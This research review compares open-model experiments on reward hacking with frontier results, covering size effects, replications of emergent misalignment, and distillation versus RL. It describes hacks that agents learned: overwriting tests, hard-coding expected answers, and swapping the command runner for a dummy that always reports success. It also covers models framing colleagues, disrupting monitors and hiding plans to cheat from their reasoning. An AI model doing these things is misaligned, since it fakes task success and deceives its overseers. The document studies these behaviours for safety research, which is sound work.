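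Inferring a size effect from released models is difficult mainly because the models also differ in how they were trained. A company's larger models may get more RL, but they may also get more safety training and cleaner environments. Companies also differ in all of these, and in the software that turns a model into an agent. *EvilGenie*, a 2025 benchmark by Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld that measures reward hacking by coding agents, has the same limitation.

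### Which predictions survive a change in size?

When the fault lies in the grader and takes little skill to exploit, the safest thing to predict from a smaller model is whether reward hacking will occur in a larger one. The rubric-grading errors, the unnecessary refusals and the exploits in Çağatan and Zhao's two grids appeared at every model size tested. In the therapist experiment, however, the smallest chat models exploited gullible users and some larger ones did not. A behaviour that safety training discourages may disappear in a larger model from the same series, at least during a short run.

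Some changes affect hacking in the same direction in small and large models, but others do not. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, a reward that checked answer keywords reduced hacking at all four model sizes. Adding ambiguous questions under that reward increased hacking at all four sizes. But describing the model as a therapist had a different effect on large models than on small ones, and consistency training may have gone from helpful to harmful as size increased. Improvements to a reward seem more likely to transfer across sizes than changes that depend on how the model interprets a prompt or how ingrained a behavior is.

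The three rewards that Yao and colleagues tested ranked in the same order at every model size, so a developer could have chosen the best one using only the 2-billion-parameter model. The ranking of the algorithms changed with size, with GRPO producing the least hacking at 2 billion parameters and DAPO the least at 8 billion.

No one has fairly tested whether the timing of reward hacking transfers across a large change in model size. *SimHack* transferred the timing of onset from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, but only with extensive sampling from the larger model. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, the panel's score peaked at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter model, at step 200 for the 14-billion one, and at step 400 for the 32-billion one, where that run ended. A stopping rule based on the two smaller models would have stopped the largest too early. But each model was trained with only one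 seed, so the differences could be noise.

Hacking rates are the hardest finding to extrapolate from small models to larger ones. In Yao and colleagues' results for the reward that checked only form, going from 2 to 8 billion parameters cut the hacking rate to 45% of its earlier value. The same proportional drop from 8 to 32 billion would have brought the rate to about 8.6%, but it was actually 18.3%. With the answer keywords, the same method predicts 8.2%, and the actual rate was 11.9%. In both cases, extrapolating from the smaller models would have underestimated how often the larger one hacked. None of the RL experiments that varied size within one set-up went beyond 32 billion parameters, so extending any of these trends to a frontier model would require a much longer extrapolation than the one that failed here.

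Model family may matter more than size, but mainly because different families are trained differently. In the therapist environment, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's highest-reward answers to gullible users were more harmful than those of either Llama 2 model, one slightly smaller and the other considerably larger. EleutherAI's tests of Qwen and gpt-oss models also point to differences between families. Important differences in training can also exist within a family, as the contrast between base and chat models of the same size shows.

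None of these experiments varied family and size independently while keeping earlier training the same, so they don't support a reliable estimate of how much each contributes. With only four training runs, a researcher would probably learn more from two sizes in each of two families than from four sizes in one. If hacking falls with size in one family and rises in the other, a researcher who tested only one family would find a trend that is wrong for the other.

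## Do open models reproduce the link from reward hacking to broader misalignment?

MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that Claude became broadly misaligned after it learned to reward hack. Because this frontier result came first, other researchers could train open models in a similar way and check whether experiments on them would have revealed the same risk. Four such attempts are public. Misalignment rose clearly in one, rose unevenly in another, and barely changed in the other two.

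### A rebuild of Anthropic's pipeline

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026) is the closest replication of Anthropic's experiment. The researchers trained four open models, the 7B and 32B versions of Olmo 3 and the 20B and 120B versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss. Olmo's developer releases the data, code and checkpoints from every stage of training, so they could train Olmo on documents about reward hacks before post-training, as Anthropic did with its model. For gpt-oss, they had to start from the finished models.

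The environment consisted of competitive programming problems with Anthropic's three hacks available. The researchers removed problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve in one try, which left little to gain from honest work. They trained with DAPO, the modified version of GRPO, in three settings:

- **Prompted.** The prompt described the hacks and told the model not to use them.
- **SDF.** The researchers fine-tuned the model on about 70,000 invented documents about the hacks, without mixing in ordinary text, and then gave it some general instruction training. The RL prompt didn't mention the hacks.
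- **Combined.** Because of a configuration mistake, some SDF models also received the prompt that described the hacks.

In the prompted setting, all four models learned to hack under most of the KL penalties tested, despite the instruction. With SDF alone, both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither gpt-oss model did. The SDF models had learned about the hacks from the documents. When asked general questions about reward hacking, they mentioned the specific hacks 25–30% of the time, against 0–7% for the original models. But before RL they almost never used a hack unprompted, so RL had few examples to reinforce. Even for the Olmo models, the researchers had to enlarge the groups and loosen a limit on updates to encourage exploration. In the combined setting, all four models learned to hack.

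The table gives misalignment rates for some of the runs that hacked. The first score, malign generalisation, is the average that Anthropic also used.

| Setting and model | Average score | Questions from Betley and colleagues | Alignment questions | Monitor disruption | Frame colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, Olmo 7B | 4.3% | 2.0% | 3.5% | 2% | 18% |
| Prompted, gpt-oss-20b | 4.1% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 18% | 4% |
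| Prompted, Olmo 32B | 6.4% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 7% | 27% |
| SDF, Olmo 7B, first seed | 12.8% | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% |
| SDF, Olmo 7B, second seed | 10.0% | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% |
| SDF, Olmo 32B, first seed | 6.3% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% |
| SDF, Olmo 32B, second seed | 5.7% | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% |
| Combined, Olmo 7B, second seed | 14.8% | 4.4% | 10.5% | 3% | 71% |

Most of the effect comes from one test. In the first SDF run of Olmo 7B, the model framed a human colleague for breaking the rules in 65% of trials, but it averaged only 4% on the other three tests. This is a serious failure, but much narrower than the pattern Anthropic described. Testing the model only with questions would have revealed very little misalignment.

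The averages also understate the models' misalignment. Golechha and colleagues dropped two of Anthropic's six evaluations. One asked about the model's goals, and the original grader had treated evasive answers as misaligned. The other required decoding a hidden message, which most of the open models couldn't do. Yet each published average is the sum of the other four rates divided by six, so the dropped tests still seem to count as zeros. Dividing by four would raise the highest SDF score from 12.8% to 19.3%. The stricter replacement grader, Claude Opus 4.6, also flagged only clearly evil intent, strategic self-interest, deception or deliberate harm, so it could miss milder misbehaviour.

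### How much of the score comes from hacking?

To isolate the effect of hacking, Golechha and colleagues ran the same RL with the loopholes closed. In the SDF setting, Olmo 32B's score was significantly higher after hacking than after this control training. The result for Olmo 7B was less clear, because the control had drifted towards misalignment.

The published account is inconsistent about whether the prompted Olmo 7B model learned to hack when trained without a KL penalty. One of the researchers says in the comments on the post that it did not, but an appendix to the post describes a run with the same model and no penalty that did. The post gives the prompted model a score of 4.0% without the penalty, almost the same as the 4.3% for the run with a penalty, which did learn to hack. If the comment and the scores are right, hacking made almost no difference to this model's score in the prompted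 setting.

Contrary to what Anthropic reported, training on the planted documents (SDF) raised the misalignment scores of Olmo 32B and gpt-oss-120b before any RL. *Research note on negated reward hacking* (June 2026), a much smaller, informal project of a few days, used the same kind of documents on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The model's average misalignment score rose from 2.3% to 6.2% with one seed and to 14.2% with another, which suggests that the size of such a shift can depend heavily on chance. The 14.2% is higher than any score that Golechha and colleagues reported after RL in the SDF setting, although the graders differed. Showing that hacking caused the misalignment therefore requires a score from before RL for each seed, and preferably more than two seeds.

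In that project, the SDF models learned to hack, while the models trained without documents never did. The SDF models mostly wrote a table of the expected answers instead of using the hacks in the documents. Misalignment stayed low and had no clear relationship to the hacking rate, but with two runs per condition, the project could have detected only a large effect.

### Models that hack without writing about it

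The KL penalty appeared to affect both how the models reasoned and how misaligned they became. With the penalty, Olmo 32B often wrote out an honest attempt to solve the problem and then submitted a hack, whereas without it the model usually described the hack first. The original comparison had only one run with the penalty and one without, so UK AISI, where the same researchers work, repeated it in June 2026 with three seeds and found the same difference. In a single pair of runs with Qwen-2.5-32B, the reasoning didn't match the hack about 70% of the time without the penalty and nearly 100% of the time with it.

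The proposed explanation is that the KL penalty pushed plans to cheat out of the model's reasoning. The penalty discourages text that the original model would have been unlikely to write, such as a plan to cheat. The three hacks worked on every problem, so a model that had memorised them gained nothing by planning them in writing. In line with this, applying the penalty only to the final code, not the reasoning, cut the mismatch by about half. A commenter who deleted the reasoning from one of the released models found that all 20 of its sampled answers still contained a hack.

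Models that openly reasoned about their hacks had about three times the misalignment rate of those that didn't. The higher rate also appeared in a model that kept the penalty and received a separate reward for honest reasoning, which is evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that removing the penalty let the model drift further in every respect. A model that repeatedly writes down a decision to cheat may learn something broader than one that produces a memorised line of code. The effect is still small, and the models had low misalignment to begin with.

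No one outside the companies knows whether frontier runs use such a penalty, so researchers can't be sure whether a stand-in should include one. A researcher who includes one by default might find little misalignment and conclude that open models don't reproduce Anthropic's result.

The result can also depend on when the model is tested. In several long runs, the model learned to hack, its reward collapsed to nearly zero, and with more training it learned to hack again, more reliably. This was prominent in Olmo 32B on an easier set of problems, and Golechha and colleagues had no explanation for it. They evaluated every checkpoint for only one run. For the others, they hand-picked one checkpoint just after hacking peaked, so they could have missed misalignment that developed later or faded.

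### Hacking without planted knowledge

The second full attempt used neither the documents nor the prompt's descriptions of hacks. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), Yudelson and Ivanov trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They trained without a KL penalty on varied software tasks, some adapted from existing environments and some designed for the study. They introduced the environments in an order meant to encourage exploration.

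Both models found hacks without much difficulty. They overwrote tests, copied the expected answers, and changed the testing software's settings to skip tests. Asked to write a compression program, a model could save the original data in a separate file, return a short string as the "compressed" version, and then read the data back from the file. In one environment designed so that no single trick would work on every task, the models found one that did, which was to replace the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reports success. gpt-oss often wrote something like "let's cheat" before hacking, while Kimi never announced it.

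Reward hacking carried over to new situations, but unevenly. The trained models hacked more on several tests they had not trained on, including ImpossibleBench and a chess environment where a model can cheat against a strong opponent. In other environments they missed opportunities that the researchers considered obvious, and they often tried the first exploit they thought of and then stopped. In a maze task, the model rarely looked for the file that calculated its reward, though it exploited the file successfully the few times it found it. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of useful tricks and a mild preference for using them, with little general drive to seek reward.

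The models showed almost no broader misalignment. On Anthropic's six evaluations, they scored around zero before and after training, except on monitor disruption. Kimi sometimes failed that evaluation both before and after RL, so hacking can't have caused the failures. The researchers ran Petri, an automated tool in which one model puts another through long, difficult scenarios and a judge scores the tested model's behaviour. They found no significant difference between the original and trained versions of gpt-oss. They also tried to provoke misalignment by adding a prompt that called reward hacking deeply unsafe. The model kept hacking, but its other behaviour didn't change.

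Yudelson and Ivanov also fine-tuned both models on examples of insecure code, the method Betley and colleagues had used to discover emergent misalignment, and both became misaligned. This shows that the tests could detect misalignment in these particular models, which makes the reward-hacking result much more informative.

### A positive result from Llama

Jose and Stastny had more success with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests and told the model about two hacks: exiting before the tests ran and writing the expected answers directly into the code. After only 24 training steps, the models that learned to hack did so nearly 100% of the time. Misalignment rose as hacking became more frequent, but not in runs where the model never learned to hack.

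Their misalignment score averages ten measures: eight from Petri, plus monitor disruption and frame colleague. Some runs started from a version of Llama that they had fine-tuned on documents presenting reward hacking as helpful to developers. Those documents alone raised the monitor disruption rate from about 0% to about 90%, before any RL, for reasons the researchers don't fully understand. Leaving that test out gives a fairer picture of what hacking added:

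| Starting model | Score before RL | Score after learning to hack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| Llama after SDF | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

Training the SDF model in a repaired environment where hacks didn't work raised its score only to 0.334, so most of the increase from 0.298 to 0.432 depended on hacking. The difference between the two kinds of starting model is also unlikely to be due to chance, because with all ten measures included, each of the four SDF runs that hacked scored higher than any of the five runs without SDF.

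The increase in the original Llama model is much less impressive, at 0.033 over a score of 0.265 before it learned to hack. That starting score was already high partly because Petri includes scenarios that pressure a model to help with harmful requests. The increase is real evidence in the direction Anthropic reported, but a researcher who ran only one or two seeds could easily have dismissed it as noise.

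### The attempts side by side

| Study | Models | How the models learned of the hacks | Tasks and hacks | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Claude | Documents or prompts | Anthropic's production coding tasks, three hacks | Strong, across many kinds of test |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B and 32B, gpt-oss-20b and 120b | Documents, prompts or both | Competitive programming, three hacks | Uneven, mostly framing a colleague |
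| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5, gpt-oss-120b | By exploring during RL | Varied software tasks, many hacks | Close to none |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama-3.3-70B | Prompts, with documents in some runs | 103 programming problems, two hacks | Small without documents, clear with them |
| *Research note on negated reward hacking* | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Documents | 103 programming problems, mostly one hack | Minimal |

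If these experiments had come before Anthropic's, a safety team using Llama or Olmo would have had reason to worry that learning to hack could make a frontier model misbehave more generally, while a team using gpt-oss-120b or Kimi would probably have seen no reason to worry. The open models therefore support the claim that the link can occur, and some of them change in the same direction as Claude, but they would have been a poor guide to how large or broad the effect would be.

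### Size, model family and earlier training

Size alone can't account for these differences. Kimi is more than a hundred times as large as Olmo 7B, yet only Olmo showed a substantial rate of framing colleagues after learning to hack. Kimi uses only about 32 billion of its parameters to produce each token, which is fewer than Llama-3.3-70B uses but still several times more than Olmo 7B. Olmo's results also show no steady trend with size, since the 32-billion-parameter model scored higher than the smaller one in the prompted setting and lower in the SDF setting. Size may still contribute, and Claude may have crossed some threshold that the open models have not, but these results provide no evidence of such a threshold.

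The case for model family is stronger. gpt-oss-120b is the only model that appears in two of the studies, and it learned to hack in both. Its misalignment barely rose in the prompted setting, fell in the combined one, and stayed near zero in Yudelson and Ivanov's varied environments. Three different kinds of training gave similar results, so the model itself is a plausible explanation.

Commenters on Yudelson and Ivanov's post suggested that Claude may have a more consistent character across situations than the open models do, so bad behaviour in one situation would be more likely to affect its behaviour in others. The main objection is that fine-tuning on insecure code did misalign gpt-oss-120b and Kimi. But consistency could matter less in fine-tuning, which makes a model reproduce someone else's bad answers, than in RL, which strengthens answers the model already gives. Nobody has tested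 the idea directly.

Some of the gap between Olmo and Claude may also come from Olmo's weak response to misalignment training of any kind, or from tests that detect little of that response. When Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 32B on insecure code, the standard method for producing emergent misalignment, its average misalignment score rose by only about 4 percentage points. Its total scores after learning to hack through RL were in a similar range, so RL may have affected the model about as much as the standard method did.

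Earlier safety training could partly explain why the results differ. OpenAI had already post-trained gpt-oss, and a commenter pointed out that Kimi's RL had included rewards for helpfulness and other values. By contrast, the Olmo models had received little or no such training, and Anthropic's SDF models went into RL after only a short warm-up. But the Llama model had been through Meta's full chat and safety training and still became more misaligned, so this training doesn't reliably prevent the effect.

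Another commenter suggested a narrower version, that emergent misalignment is more likely when RL begins from a model that has not already been trained to reason at length. This fits the results better, since the Olmo and Llama models in these studies had not had that training, while gpt-oss, Kimi and OpenAI's o3-mini had. The fit isn't perfect, because gpt-oss-20b took misaligned actions in 18% of monitor disruption trials. The pattern also comes from a handful of models that differ in many other ways, and people noticed it only after seeing the results. One possible reason for the pattern is that earlier RL has already taught reasoning models various shortcuts without making them malicious, so learning another shortcut changes their behavior elsewhere less.

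If that is right, an older model could show more emergent misalignment than a current frontier model would under the same training. That would be a drawback of using older models, which researchers sometimes choose because they give a cleaner view of what RL does.

### Planted knowledge, types of hack and realism

Yudelson and Ivanov wonder whether their models stayed well behaved because they had never been trained on documents about reward hacking. Planted documents might teach a model to group many separate tricks into one trait and associate it with bad character. The Llama experiment gives the best evidence for this, since hacking raised the score about four times as much after SDF as without it. Those documents described hacking favourably, yet they seem to have strengthened its association with misalignment, perhaps simply by mentioning it so often.

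However, planted documents aren't necessary for the link. Anthropic found it when only the prompt described the hacks, and so did Jose and Stastny. Such a prompt might act like the documents, because it names the hacks and can make clear that they are improper. But if breaking an explicit rule were enough to cause broad misalignment, Yudelson and Ivanov's prompt calling hacking unsafe should have had more effect. They introduced it only after the model had learned to hack, so this test is weaker than one that used the prompt from the start.

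Training a model on more hacks, and more varied ones, could either increase or decrease misalignment. Golechha and colleagues suspect that their models only memorised three tricks, and that a wider range would force a model to learn a general habit of seeking reward, which would make it more misaligned. Yudelson and Ivanov had the same intuition when they built their environments, but they found less misalignment than anyone else. They now consider the opposite possibility, that a model with one reliable trick learns cheating as part of its character, while a model with many tricks learns them as ordinary techniques.

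Neither version fits all the evidence. The Qwen project involved mostly one simple hack and produced minimal misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov think Anthropic's environments are probably more varied than their own. If so, variety can't be what prevented misalignment in Yudelson and Ivanov's models. The results on hidden reasoning also suggest that memorised hacks lead to less misalignment than hacks the model thinks through. But gpt-oss openly wrote about cheating in Yudelson and Ivanov's experiment and still scored near zero on misalignment, so open reasoning isn't enough to produce it.

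The link can appear without realistic training environments, though realism may make it stronger or broader. Anthropic's environments came from actual product training, but Llama also became more misaligned after practising on 103 altered exercises. Yudelson and Ivanov included tasks based on real software projects and did not find the link.

### Too little training

An outside team can almost always question whether a longer run would have changed the result, but extra steps matter less than how much the model changes while it switches from honest attempts to hacks. In the Llama experiment, misalignment appeared within 24 steps and stopped rising once almost every answer was a hack. This is expected with GRPO, because a group in which every attempt succeeds no longer changes the model.

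By that measure, gpt-oss had enough training in Yudelson and Ivanov's experiment to hack frequently, but it did not become broadly misaligned. The argument is weaker for Kimi because its training went less smoothly and it never found hacks in one of the main software environments. Yudelson and Ivanov also acknowledge that they may have tried too few seeds and settings, and that gpt-oss began producing random text near the end of its run. They discarded that part, but whatever caused the random text could have affected earlier checkpoints. Their result is therefore stronger evidence about gpt-oss than about trillion-parameter models in general.

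In one study, gpt-oss-120b failed to learn hacking from planted documents, but in the other it found many hacks without any help. The second study used different environments and ordered the tasks to encourage exploration. Whether an open model learns to hack can therefore depend on choices about the training setup that are unrelated to the model's size or character. Researchers can test what hacking leads to only if the model does hack.

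No single explanation accounts for all the results, and the studies changed too many things at once to show how several explanations might combine. The best-supported reading is that the starting model matters a great deal and that planted knowledge can amplify the effect. Researchers could test the first part with relatively few resources by using Olmo 3, which lets them start from different stages of the same model's development. They could run identical RL, with the same hacks and several seeds, from one checkpoint before the model learned to reason at length and one after. Repeating the runs on versions of both checkpoints with planted documents would test the second part. If only the earlier checkpoint became misaligned, researchers would need to match a frontier model's training stage before using a small model to predict its behaviour.

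## What does imitating a frontier agent teach that reinforcement learning does not, and the reverse?

A researcher who can't reproduce a frontier model's training may still be able to copy the model's behaviour in a distilled agent. The agent can look very much like its teacher, but it learned by predicting what the teacher would do, whereas the teacher learned at least partly from its own successes and failures.

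### The two objectives

SFT adjusts the student's weights to reduce a quantity called the loss. For agents, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, write the loss as a sum over every token (a word or piece of a word) in the teacher's actions:

SFT loss = −Σ log *π*(token | everything before it)

Here *π* is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher wrote. A token with a high probability adds almost nothing to the loss and an unlikely one adds a lot, so training raises the probability of whatever the teacher wrote. The environment's replies, such as error messages, stay in the context but don't count towards the loss, so the student learns to respond to them but not to produce them.

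RL works on the student's own attempts. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, give its basic update, known as the policy gradient:

change in weights ∝ average over the student's attempts of [*R* × ∇ log *π*(attempt)]

*R* is the attempt's score, and ∇ log *π*(attempt) is the direction of weight change that most quickly makes that sequence of actions more likely. An attempt that scores 1 contributes its full gradient to the update, and one that scores 0 contributes nothing. GRPO replaces *R* with the advantage, so attempts that score below their group's average become less likely.

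The SFT update has the same form, except that the attempts are the teacher's and *R* is always 1. The two methods therefore differ in who made the attempts and in what decides how much each attempt counts. Researchers can combine these choices in other ways too:

| Method | Whose attempts | What decides their weight |
|---|---|---|
| Plain distillation | The teacher's | All count equally |
| Filtered distillation | The teacher's | Only successes count |
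| Fine-tuning on the model's own successes | The student's | Only successes count |
| On-policy distillation | The student's | The teacher's probability for each token |
| RL with GRPO | The student's | Score compared with the group's average |

Suppose that in recordings of a teacher agent facing a failing test suite, the teacher repairs the program 70% of the time, adds a special case that satisfies only the failing test 20% of the time, and gives up 10% of the time. A perfect imitator will match these proportions. If researchers first remove the recordings in which the tests still fail, the imitator will repair the program 78% of the time and add the special case 22% of the time.

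An RL learner instead starts from its own existing behavior. The repair and the special case both pass, so they earn the same reward, and training strengthens whichever one the model tries. The model could end up using the special case almost never or almost always, regardless of how often the frontier agent uses it.

Imitation has a fixed target, because the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's, whereas RL keeps changing the model as long as some attempts score better than others. Imitation also provides far more information per attempt. A recording with 20,000 tokens of actions provides 20,000 predictions to correct, while an RL attempt of the same length may provide a single score.

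Imitation can teach an action that the student would never have tried, while RL can reinforce only the actions the student tries. But RL can find a solution that appears in no recording. *PACT* (2026) points out that imitation can hold a model too closely to one expert's route when several would work, so imitation may even discourage such a solution.

### Drift on long tasks

An imitator is trained only on situations its teacher got into. If it makes a mistake the teacher never made, it faces a situation with no example to follow, and its next action is more likely to be wrong too. This mismatch between the situations in training and those in use is called covariate shift, or drift.

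If the student has a 1% chance at each step of leaving the situations its demonstrations cover, the chance that it has not left after *T* steps is 0.99^*T*. That is about 60% for a 50-step task, 45% for 80 steps and 13% for 200. If it never returns, it spends an average of about 11 steps of a 50-step task in unfamiliar situations, and about 37 steps of a 100-step task. Doubling the task's length therefore more than triples the number of steps for which imitation has not prepared the student. Real agents sometimes recover, so these figures are pessimistic for any given error rate.

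Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, measured drift in coding agents with 7 and 32 billion parameters that had learned from recordings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran the students and Claude on the same ten software problems. At each turn, they converted the history of each attempt into a list of numbers representing its content, then calculated how far the students' histories were from Claude's. The distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then kept rising. Two random samples of Claude's own attempts stayed close together throughout, so ordinary variation doesn't explain the gap. Ten problems is a small sample, and a different history isn't necessarily a worse one, but the pattern matches the drift argument's prediction.

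Training on the student's own attempts addresses drift because those attempts contain the student's mistakes. Attempts that recover from a mistake score better than those that don't, so RL strengthens the recovery. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in Qwen3-4B trained with GRPO on a grid game and a multi-turn programming task. The researchers compared the quality of the model's next actions before and after RL in identical situations.

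| Measure | Grid game | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model acts better, all situations | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| Trained model acts better, just after an inserted error | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Original model finishes the task after the error | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Trained model finishes the task after the error | 51.3% | 38.5% |

Zhu and colleagues found that in a typical situation, RL did not improve the model's next action and may have made it slightly worse. RL helped after errors and late in a task, but this benefit shrank or disappeared when the model had few turns. They compared the trained model with its own starting point, not with an imitator, so their result doesn't show that distilled agents recover badly. It does suggest that we should expect a distilled agent to differ most from a teacher that has been through a lot of RL after errors and late in a task. This is a problem for safety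 researchers who use distilled agents as stand-ins, because an agent has the most to gain from a hack when its honest attempts have just failed.

Imitation can also reduce drift. In an older method called DAgger, the student acts and an expert supplies the action it would have taken in each situation the student reaches. Lauffer and colleagues adapted this by letting the student start a task, handing the task to Claude at a random turn, and training the student only on Claude's part. In one case the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug before Claude found and fixed it. A 32-billion-parameter student trained on 961 of these corrections and 2,000 ordinary recordings solved 40.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. When trained on 3,000 ordinary recordings instead, it solved 36.0%. Slinko and colleagues found that two evaluations of the same model on this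 benchmark can differ by up to 4.8 points, so this gap is weak evidence by itself, but corrections also helped at the smaller model size.

Training on the student's own attempts isn't enough, however. When Lauffer and colleagues fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter student on its own successful attempts, it became much worse. Some of these attempts contained long loops in which the model kept rereading the same file, and training reinforced the loops. The researchers removed the most obvious cases, but performance still fell. Unlike GRPO, this method can't make bad attempts less likely, so it is a poor guide to what RL would have done. But GRPO can also reinforce useless steps in a successful attempt.

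In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores each token of the student's attempts. *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) reports that the method has become increasingly common in post-training. On long tasks, however, *TCOD* (2026) reports that the student's errors accumulate until it reaches situations the teacher would rarely be in, where the teacher's scores become unreliable. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) found the same growing mismatch, and longer training did not remove it. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) describes two conflicting requirements for training situations, which should be close to those the student will meet but also to those the teacher can score reliably. RL avoids the second requirement because its score comes from the environment.

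### How researchers make a distilled agent

Slinko and colleagues at the software company JetBrains describe a typical recipe in enough detail to follow. Their student was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open programming model.

1. **Collect trajectories.** They used a public collection of about 25,000 recordings of agents fixing software bugs. In 39% of them, the final program passed the tests. They sampled 5,000 of these successes and 5,000 failures.
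2. **Filter by outcome.** The standard recipe, rejection sampling, keeps only the successes. Slinko and colleagues kept the failures too and looked for the useful parts.
3. **Label the steps.** Claude Sonnet 4 marked each step of the failed attempts as good, unnecessary or harmful, at a cost of $660. It marked about 7% as harmful.
4. **Train.** The student learned to predict the teacher's actions, except that harmful steps did not count towards the loss. Those steps stayed in the context, so the student could learn how to continue after a mistake without learning to make it.

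They tested each version seven times on SWE-bench Verified. The figure for failures alone combines three separate training runs.

| Recordings used in training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| 5,000 failures | 28.5% |
| 5,000 successes | 30.9% |
| Both | 28.5% |
| Both, without the harmful steps in the failures | 32.2% |

Leaving out harmful steps probably gives a small improvement over training on successes alone (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3 points). Leaving them out of the successful recordings reduced the result to 29.4%. Labelling errors may be part of the reason. Researchers labelled 444 steps by hand and found that about 40% of the ones Claude had called harmful were not.

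The second row matters most for the comparison with RL. Training only on failures produced about 90% of the improvement that came from training on successes. A GRPO learner would have learned nothing from 5,000 attempts that all failed, but an imitator could still learn from the failures because most of their steps were sensible. Much of what the student learned was probably how to work, such as how to operate the tools, find the relevant file and submit a repair.

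Filtering also changes which of the teacher's behaviors the student learns. A student trained only on successes imitates how the teacher acts when it succeeds, and one trained without harmful steps imitates an edited version of the teacher. That makes sense when the goal is a student that programs better. A researcher who wants to know how often the teacher does something undesirable should start with unfiltered recordings and report anything removed.

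### Style and ability

Early models trained to imitate a stronger model learned its style much more easily than its abilities. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best imitator's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The imitators' answers were confident and well organised, but often false. On tests of knowledge, coding and problem-solving, the imitators were no better than the models they started from, and more imitation data didn't help.

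Narrow imitation worked far better even then. After training on about 6,000 synthetic examples of one kind of factual question, the models approached ChatGPT's accuracy on that kind of question. Since then, better open models and much larger sets of recordings have made broader imitation work as well. For *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned open models on 800,000 samples produced with R1, its large reasoning model. It also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with RL for more than 10,000 steps, which allows a direct comparison:

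| Test | After its own RL | After imitating R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The comparison is between what a small model learns through its own RL and what it learns by imitating R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that learned to reason through large-scale RL. The results therefore don't show that imitation teaches reasoning better than RL does. None of the four tests involved an agent using tools over many steps.

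DeepSeek's first attempts at RL on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, because the models began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. A later 7-billion-parameter model, already specialised in mathematics, did improve. If a habit depends on long and competent reasoning, a small model trained with RL may never develop it. A distilled agent can display the habit, but researchers can't use it to observe how the habit develops.

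### Does imitation generalise worse?

A distilled agent is most useful if it behaves like its teacher in situations that the recordings don't cover. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) gave a well-known reason to doubt that it will. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B to follow directions through a city using compass points, then tested it with commands such as "left" and "slightly right". Accuracy per step under the new commands rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with RL and fell from 80.8% to 1.3% with further SFT. In a card game where the model had to combine four numbers to make 24, they changed the values of the picture cards after training. Accuracy rose from 11.5% to 15.0% with RL and fell from 11.5% to 3.4% with SFT.

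The models in the RL condition had already had some SFT, which they needed to produce answers in a usable format. The experiment therefore compares adding RL with adding more SFT.

Later work attributes much of SFT's failure to the training data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that models trained on one fixed set of instructions learned to ignore them. Varying the instructions during training and including worked reasoning in the examples let SFT match or beat RL on the paper's tests. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that Chu and colleagues' examples had no long reasoning. The amount of data also matters, since RL generates many attempts while SFT often gets a small fixed dataset. Hou, Zhang and colleagues report in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) that SFT generalised as well as RL when both had the same total budget of attempts,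 and better when the examples also came from a careful mixture of sources instead of only a larger model.

For agents that call tools, the training methods differ little on average. In *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) trained six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on three collections of tool-use examples and a mixture of them. When the test came from the same collection as the training examples, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did best in 15 of 18 cases. When the test came from a different collection, GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, did best in 29 of 54 cases, but its average lead over SFT was less than one percentage point.

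Individual results varied widely around that average, in both directions. When the 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained on one collection and tested on another, its score fell from 68.1% to 43.5% with SFT but rose to 72.8% with GRPO. When the 32-billion-parameter model was trained on a different collection and given the same test, its score rose from 78.3% to 81.5% with SFT but fell to 57.0% with GRPO. The tests checked whether the model's tool calls matched a reference answer, so they were unlikely to reveal drift over a long task. GRPO also used much more computation per example than SFT.

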